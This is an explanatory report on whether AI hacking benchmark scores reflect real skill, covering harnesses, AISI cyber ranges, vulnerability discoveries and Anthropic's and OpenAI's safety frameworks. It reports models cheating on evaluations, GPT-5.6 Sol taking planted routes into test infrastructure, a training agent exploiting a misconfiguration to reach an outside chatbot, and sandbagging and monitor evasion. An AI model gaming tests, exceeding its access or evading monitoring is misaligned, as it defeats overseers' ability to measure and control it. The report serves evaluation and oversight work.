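Some evaluators treat any gain from a harness as real ability, because attackers can build harnesses too and will use whatever works. On this view, the plain model's score reflects the poor software around it, and the best score anyone has achieved is the closest estimate of the danger. The history of InterCode-CTF supports this view, because the early low scores understated what the models could do.

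Others suspect that the harness contains human knowledge of the test. They think its developers have read the tasks, seen where the model fails and written software that steers it past those points, so the model gets credit for what the developers worked out.

A claim by the security company Armadin fits either view. Its co-founder David Slater told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. The article gives no scores or list of benchmarks, and Armadin benefits from the claim because it sells attacks by AI agents to companies that want to test their defenses. Armadin also used extra training and human expertise, so even if the claim is true, the harness was only part of the reason.

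If it is true, a skilled criminal group might also build a much stronger agent in a month. It would also mean that a specialist team can beat any public benchmark with a month's work, so a high score would mainly show that somebody made the effort. Slater seems closer to this second interpretation. He called the public benchmarks "useless" and said the field was very far from measuring whether an agent could do something dangerous in a real environment.

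If experts write their knowledge of hacking into a harness and a novice can then use it to break into systems the experts never saw, the model and harness together are dangerous, even though the experts supplied the knowledge. Where the knowledge came from does matter for deciding what to restrict. Wei and colleagues excluded outside expertise because it would obscure how much of the risk came from the model. If most of the danger comes from the harness, safeguards on one model will do little good, because an attacker can plug in another.

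### Testing whether the gain transfers

Testing a harness on new tasks can help distinguish the two views. If the harness brings out real ability, it should also help on tasks its developers have never seen, without further changes. If it contains knowledge of the test, most of the gain should disappear on those tasks.

The evaluator has to run both the old and the new harness on the new tasks, since those may be harder or easier. Here is an invented example:

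| | Old harness | New harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the developers worked with | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| New tasks, if most of the gain is general | 30% | 54% | 24 points |
| New tasks, if most of it is tailoring | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

In the middle row, four fifths of the new harness's gain over the old one remains on the new tasks. The new harness scores 16 points lower on those tasks than on the familiar ones, but that drop alone doesn't show tailoring, because the old harness also does worse on them. A test of this kind also needs plenty of tasks, because with 40 new ones, three points is about one task.

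It also matters how much the test tasks differ from those used to develop the harness. Wei and colleagues showed that improvements made on 54 challenges carried over to 36 others, but all 90 came from the same high-school contest. Although this rules out a harness that works only on the challenges its developers used, it doesn't show that the improved agent would do better against a company's network.

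Gains from a harness can shrink a great deal on tasks unlike those it was developed on. Benkraouda and colleagues point out that ReAct and Reflexion had improved success by 20 to 34 points on the simulated physical tasks their inventors used, compared with under three points on picoCTF and seven to 12 on the university-level challenges. Prompts written for a narrow subject can do better within it. The paper cites a study of malware analysis in which specialized prompts scored 77% and a generic one 49.5%. A gain like that may be real for malware analysis but no help on other tasks.

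A good objection to the transfer test is that attackers can tailor their tools too. A group that has chosen one company to attack may be able to study its software for months and practice on a copy, a possibility Wei and colleagues include in their threat model. A test that forbids new tailoring would underestimate such a group, though it would be about right for criminals who attack thousands of strangers and can't prepare for each one.

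For the patient group, the useful measurement is how much skilled work each new target requires. If an expert has to spend four weeks adapting the harness every time, the group is still limited by the expert's time. It no longer needs the expert if the model can adapt the harness itself for $36, as it partly did on the high-school challenges.

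## Harder tests that showed the skill was real

An evaluator who doubts a high score can give the model a harder task that has no published solution. Several evaluators did this in 2026, mostly with hacking tasks, and the strongest models kept passing. Shortcuts had inflated some of the earlier scores, but anyone who attributed those scores entirely to shortcuts would have badly underestimated the models.

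### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag tasks for its tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building its own networks because the public tasks were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring a real attacker would face.

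AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to find its way around, steal credentials, take over one machine after another and finally extract data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

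A capture-the-flag task is usually scored all or nothing, but on a range AISI also records how far the model got. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of that scale into nine milestones.

The length of the chain makes it hard to finish by luck or memory. If a model has the same probability *p* of getting through each of *n* steps, its chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. For 32 steps, a 90% chance per step gives only a 3% chance of finishing, while 98% gives 52%. A model that remembered how to do one step would still have 31 to go. Some steps are much harder than others and a model can retry the ones it fails, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within a few months.

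### The Last Ones

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Its seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, more than half the total. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

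AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds that GPT-5.5 also finished three times in ten, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times. A rise from three to six could easily be chance. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. That range involves industrial control systems, and no model had completed it before. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck on the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

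Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That many tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, The Decoder reports. The models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so AISI expects that a higher limit would have produced better results.

The Last Ones is an easy target in other ways. AISI deliberately left a route through it, the network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

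### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has security software on its machines (endpoint protection), encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. AISI gave the model only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

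AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The typical times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Range | Successes | Budget or typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
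| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | Median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated fault. Zero Energy's network has no planned route, so it has no fixed number of steps like the 32 in The Last Ones.

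The usual shortcuts can't explain these results. The network was new and the models had no internet access, so they couldn't remember a solution or look one up. AISI also describes them forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, rather than just working through a list of standard attacks. It had seen none of these behaviours in its earlier ranges.

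The one loophole was a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the result is poor evidence that they can get into such a network from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold, and that the next version will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately. But the loophole can't have been enough to solve the range, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes close to completing The Last Ones, presumably faced the same router and failed every time.

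Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, at 95% confidence. AISI would need to test the model on more networks to estimate how often it would succeed against other companies, because more runs on this one would only measure how consistent the model is there.

AISI lists many other differences from a real company. It switched off the models' safeguards. The endpoint protection was automatic, and no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The software lacked updates released since September. There were no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

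Some of the conditions held the models back. The models worked without human help, and a better harness or a larger budget might have improved their results. Thesis9 quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so its failures don't show that it lacks the ability.

### Attacks that nobody had found before

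A model can't look up or remember the answer to a test if even the evaluator doesn't know it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method of proving that a message is authentic. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Researchers found the attack using Mythos Preview, and it halved HAWK's effective key strength. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

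HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Hacker News (2026). This is stronger confirmation than a grading program could give, because the designers had good reason to look for a mistake. One of them works with researchers at Leiden University, which also accepts the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

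The attack endangered nobody directly, since no production system was using HAWK. Weakening a signature scheme on paper is also very different from breaking into a company's network. Companies are more likely to announce successes than failures, so one published attack doesn't show how often the model would find another. But one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, and this one can't have come from a leaked answer.

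Irregular, the company that caught GLM-5.3 using remembered code, has a larger test of the same kind. Its FrontierCyber suite asks models to achieve a specific security objective against real, current software and hardware. Nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route in advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

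| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the predictions were only a rough guide to what models find difficult.

GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system and another in a common browser's JavaScript engine. The browser attack alone would not have worked against ordinary users, because Irregular had turned off a layer of protection that they have. Not all 86 successes involved new flaws, since a model could solve some of the challenges by exploiting a known one. Still, the new flaws were in real products, and their makers would have fixed them if they had known.

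### Kimi K3

A good test should also show when a model is less capable. If models were passing because of a public write-up or a loophole in the scoring, we would expect weaker models to pass too.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best US models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. On ExploitBench, the test built from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

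One test is a long attack on a network and the other is a series of attacks on a single program, but Kimi K3 ranked above GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, and well below the leaders on both. Construct validity requires this kind of agreement between different tests. A quirk in one test could produce a gap between models, but two unrelated quirks are much less likely to produce the same ranking.

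Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which is not statistically distinguishable from Mythos Preview's three in ten in April. The number of steps completed is a better measure of the difference between Kimi K3 and the leaders, and providing that measure is the main advantage of partial credit.

Refusals don't explain the gap, because the institutes tested the US models with safeguards disabled, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. However, the institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 can still be dangerous even though it trails the leading models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, much as AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview three months earlier.

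### Scenarios built from real incidents

Irregular bases its ranges on attacks that happened, while most ranges come from experts imagining a plausible network. According to *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's staff study an incident and extract the attackers' decisions and constraints. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. Then they build a new network in which a model would face similar choices.

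The networks include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and some have simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. Others have useful information buried in meeting recordings. Irregular can test a single skill, one branch of the tree, or a whole campaign with several possible routes and dead ends. It looks for failures that single-skill tests miss, such as a model continuing with a plan that its own earlier mistake has made impossible.

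Irregular builds each layout from scratch and keeps the scenarios private, which protects them from memorization. A model may still remember the general strategy from news reports about the original incident, but it would have to apply that strategy to an unfamiliar network. Because the scenarios are private, however, outsiders can't check them for loopholes. Irregular also works closely with the developers whose models it tests.

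When Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* announced its scenario tests, no model had solved any of them. GPT-6 Astra later averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular's easier test of single-skill network attacks showed almost none of this progress, with Astra scoring 100% and Sol 94%.

### Defended targets

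These results cover office networks, industrial systems, commercial software and cryptography. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes another test, by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but its results are consistent with the others. It is very unlikely that unrelated testing mistakes produced all of these results. The break-in at Hugging Face also showed the skill on a network that no evaluator had built.

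It is much less clear how well the models would do against a target with good defenses. Irregular says GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Yet the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, 11 times out of 11. Both claims can be true if Irregular means a higher standard by "fully hardened". Zero Energy had some important protections switched off and a router that let the models past the outer layer, so it was hardened only compared with The Last Ones.

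The models are particularly weak at evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it was better at almost everything else. Nobody was watching for attacks in Zero Energy, so it couldn't test whether a security team would have noticed the models during a 15-hour attack and shut them out. A team that responds quickly might stop an attacker who can get past every automatic control.

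The lack of visible damage after a model's release is reasonable evidence about how much harm to expect, but poor evidence about the model's ability. Epoch AI describes how some sceptics argue against alarm about Mythos Preview by pointing out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking benchmarks and its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. But even with a capable model, a catastrophe would follow only if somebody wanted to cause it, got round the developer's safeguards and chose a target that couldn't recover. GPT-5.5 showed its ability by completing The Last Ones, regardless of whether anyone has used it to cause harm.

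Harder tests don't always confirm the easier ones. In biology, the laboratory trial found far less benefit to novices than the written tests had suggested. The hacking results are good evidence that high hacking scores reflected real skill, but they don't show that high scores in other subjects do.

### How long a range lasts

Models are quickly becoming able to complete the ranges used to test them. In April, one model had completed The Last Ones, and by late July four closed models and Kimi K3 had. Models solved another range, Zero Energy, the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

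A range that a model always completes can show further improvement only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, but AISI can't tell from their perfect records which would do better on a harder network. AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks has the same problem. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon.

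Replacing the contents of a test is quicker than building a new range. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap may be due partly to memory and partly to the newer flaws being harder to exploit. The 39.0% is more useful for a policy about future attacks, and it is high enough to show that the perfect score did not come entirely from recall.

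Models can cheat on ranges too. AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and a large simulated network has more parts that evaluators can misconfigure than a single puzzle does. The router in Zero Energy was misconfigured even though experts had reviewed the network's design. AISI has also published a technical report on the range, and later models may have been trained on it. If AISI keeps using Zero Energy, it will need to change the layout and check whether models can still get through the network.

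AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. That would test evasion and be harder to pass by exploiting a mistake in the range, because a defender can notice and correct it. But the score would depend on how good the defenders were that day, making it harder to compare models tested in different months.

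## How current safety policies turn scores into decisions

Developers decide how to respond to test results under safety policies they write themselves. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Twelve companies had such policies after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

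Safety policies were originally conceived as if-then rules: if a model reaches a certain level of ability, then a certain set of safeguards applies. Google DeepMind's version uses early-warning thresholds, which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches that level. Any such rule requires someone to be able to tell whether a model has reached the level. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that they sometimes can't, and their current policies leave much to judgment.

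### Precautionary safeguards for biology

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, ASL-3 was stricter, and the higher levels were largely undefined. The ASL-3 rules for released models mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons made by people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections of ASL-3 as a precaution, making it the first model under that standard. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' messages and the model's replies and block dangerous content. Anthropic has kept these protections and says they proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

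Under a precautionary rule like this, whether a pass was genuine matters less. An evaluator who discovers that a model passed by picking the longest answer can discard the result, but still lacks the evidence of safety that a genuine failure would have given. The developer keeps the safeguards on because it still can't rule out the danger. This hurts biologists and other legitimate users whose questions the classifiers block by mistake.

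### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, explaining that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests alone don't support a strong argument that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous too. This was partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, as happened with the 2025 trial of 153 novices.

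When a model might have passed a test without the relevant skill, Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Doubt about the test was much more damaging to that goal, because a company can't expect competitors to restrict their products on a suspicion.

Ambiguous tests were one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. It also cited slow government action and said it might be unable to put the higher-level safeguards in place alone. A RAND report had described the highest of its own security standards as "currently not possible". Better tests alone would therefore not have been enough to keep the old policy in place.

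### Risk reports instead of triggers

The latest revision covered here, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It still has capability thresholds, four of them:

- AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
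- AI with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe
- AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams

None of these thresholds is for hacking, so a perfect score on Cybench would not by itself cross any of them. Hacking skill could still matter to the sabotage threshold, since a model that can break into its developer's systems has more ways to do damage.

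The policy also doesn't specify which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic says it can't yet do so in advance. Instead, it recommends that any developer whose model has reached a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm remains unlikely. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It separately lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

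Anthropic publishes the reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the threat models, the test results and other evidence, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the method. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too.

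This arrangement suits doubtful results better than a trigger, which needs a yes or a no. In a report, Anthropic can explain that a model passed, that reviewers found signs of cheating, and that a rerun gave a different answer. But the arrangement also gives Anthropic more room to explain away a result it doesn't like. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

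Outside review is the obvious check on this, but Anthropic's policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for one. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, and they would see a nearly unredacted version of the report. The policy also has an outside party check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but that check doesn't assess whether its conclusions were right.

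### AI research after the tests ran out

Anthropic handled doubt about AI research differently from doubt about biology. In March 2025 it split its AI-research threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic turned to its survey of 16 employees.

On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out confidently was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In biology, by contrast, similar doubt had led the company to act as if the model might have crossed the relevant threshold.

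The practical difference was smaller than this suggests. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on its judgment about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

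The current AI-research threshold is much higher than AI R&D-4. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

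Doubling the speed means making two years of normal progress in one. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

A model can't meet the second condition by memorizing answers to one test, but the condition is still open to some of the same errors. Anthropic has to measure progress in overall capability, and if it uses benchmarks that newer models increasingly cheat on, progress will look faster than it is. It is also hard to know how much of a speed-up came from AI and how much from hiring or more computing power.

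METR's finding in October that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic bears directly on this condition. METR was unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so the finding doesn't settle whether the condition has been met. Outside review can become compulsory for a model past this threshold, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

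OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps closer to the original if-then idea. It tracks three areas and defines two levels in each:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself with suitable equipment |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help |
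| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

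OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

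A shortcut that raises a score is not very dangerous under this procedure. It may cause a false alarm, but the group can order a deep dive to check the result. Scores that are too low are a bigger problem, because if no test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action.

Evaluators can cause this mistake by counting every cheated run as a failure, as Claude Opus 4.8's results on Cybench showed. An indicative threshold of 50% would have fallen between the model's raw score and its score with cheated runs counted as failures, so the choice of scoring rule would have determined whether anyone looked further.

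The framework also guards against some other causes of low scores. OpenAI commits to testing models at their highest settings, with the best harnesses, and in a version that rarely refuses. The framework also covers "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it must either work around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

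The group must also use what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", which includes considering how sound the test methods were. It can therefore discount a contaminated pass, though the framework doesn't specify how much evidence of contamination this requires. METR used the same kind of wider evidence when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below Critical for self-improvement.

### What a pass can establish

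OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is more explicit about doubtful passes. It states that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". OpenAI also looks for other evidence, including attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

A hypothetical example shows why a pass and a failure can differ so much in value as evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to have a dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass a certain test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 90% of the time because the test has shortcuts.

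| | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the ability pass 90% of the time | 51% | 33% |
| Models without the ability pass 10% of the time | 90% | 5% |

With the shortcuts in place, an evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass and should be only mildly reassured by a failure. Closing the shortcuts makes both results informative. OpenAI's wording is right for a test like the one in the first row, but a good test can do more than fail to rule something out.

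OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's ability as a lower bound, since better tools may later bring out more. That is sensible when the model solved the tasks itself, but a score inflated by cheating isn't a lower bound on the model's ability. The framework doesn't make this exception, although the judgment about test methods leaves room for it.

When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI errs on the side of caution, as Anthropic did in biology. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they had.

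The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sorts abilities related to loss of control into tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods and might exploit gaps in monitoring. So a model that cheated on a hacking test and hid it well could lose its score on that test and move up a loss-of-control tier for the same behavior. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

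### How OpenAI classified Astra

Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company designated as Critical. The decision took less than a month, and its strength changed during that time.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments from the previous few days. By August 18, the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met it.

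OpenAI worried that contamination might have affected Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built the newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra scored much lower on this version, but it still ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, using much less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

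Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser attack, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.

This is a good way to handle a suspicious pass. OpenAI looked for more evidence instead of relying on the perfect score or dismissing the model's ability because the score might be contaminated. Each new piece of evidence was harder to get by a shortcut than the one before, ending with flaws that nobody had published.

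It is less clear that the evidence matches the wording of the threshold. One condition for Critical is that a model can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system. Irregular, which also tested the model, found that its abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used either point to argue against it.

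OpenAI reached the opposite judgment, and later evidence mostly supports it. The other condition for Critical is carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range comes close to meeting that condition, though how close depends on whether Zero Energy counts as hardened.

The designation led to extra computing use and training delays. From August 7, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The pause was partly a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the test results did not cause all of the delay.

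OpenAI continued smaller-scale training of Astra under stricter controls, even though the 2025 framework calls for a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI specified them while this training continued, and by September 1 it considered them sufficient for release. Because the framework hadn't defined the Critical standard in advance, outsiders had no fixed rule for checking that conclusion.

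OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to use those routes in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks. This is encouraging, although Astra might have behaved differently if it had not recognized the situation as a test. OpenAI used the result as evidence about alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. The result is also useful for interpreting scores, because they need less correction when a model doesn't take shortcuts.

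### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, describes part of it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. (In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scores well.)

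OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star." It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, also discusses safety cases and explains how the company controls models from training to release.

Under a threshold, the developer can carry on until a test result gives it a reason to stop, so weak tests favour carrying on. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to justify continuing. If it argues that the model isn't capable enough to do harm, it has to defend the low score, including how it counted cheated runs. This advantage of a safety case is much smaller if the developer also decides whether its own argument is good enough.

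The November document divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

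Some controls don't depend on a capability score. OpenAI now trains all its leading models without an internet connection and monitors everything they do during research, because it says it can't yet rely on alignment alone. A mistaken test result does less damage if these precautions are in place anyway.

An incident on September 20 tested these controls. An agent working on a search task in training exploited a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. This closely resembles solution contamination, and OpenAI might once have treated it as a flaw in the exercise. In June, its on-call staff had seen no need to stop the suspicious ExploitGym run. This time the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes, a person began checking it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most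 capable models until October 1.

### Laws that require a published framework

These policies began as voluntary commitments, but governments have started to require similar ones. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as examples of rules that require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

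Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document and meets the legal requirements with separate documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet those requirements. It is OpenAI's official framework under the Californian law and the public summary of its safety framework under the European code. Its statement that passing a test doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold is therefore part of what OpenAI has told regulators about its methods, as well as advice to its own staff.

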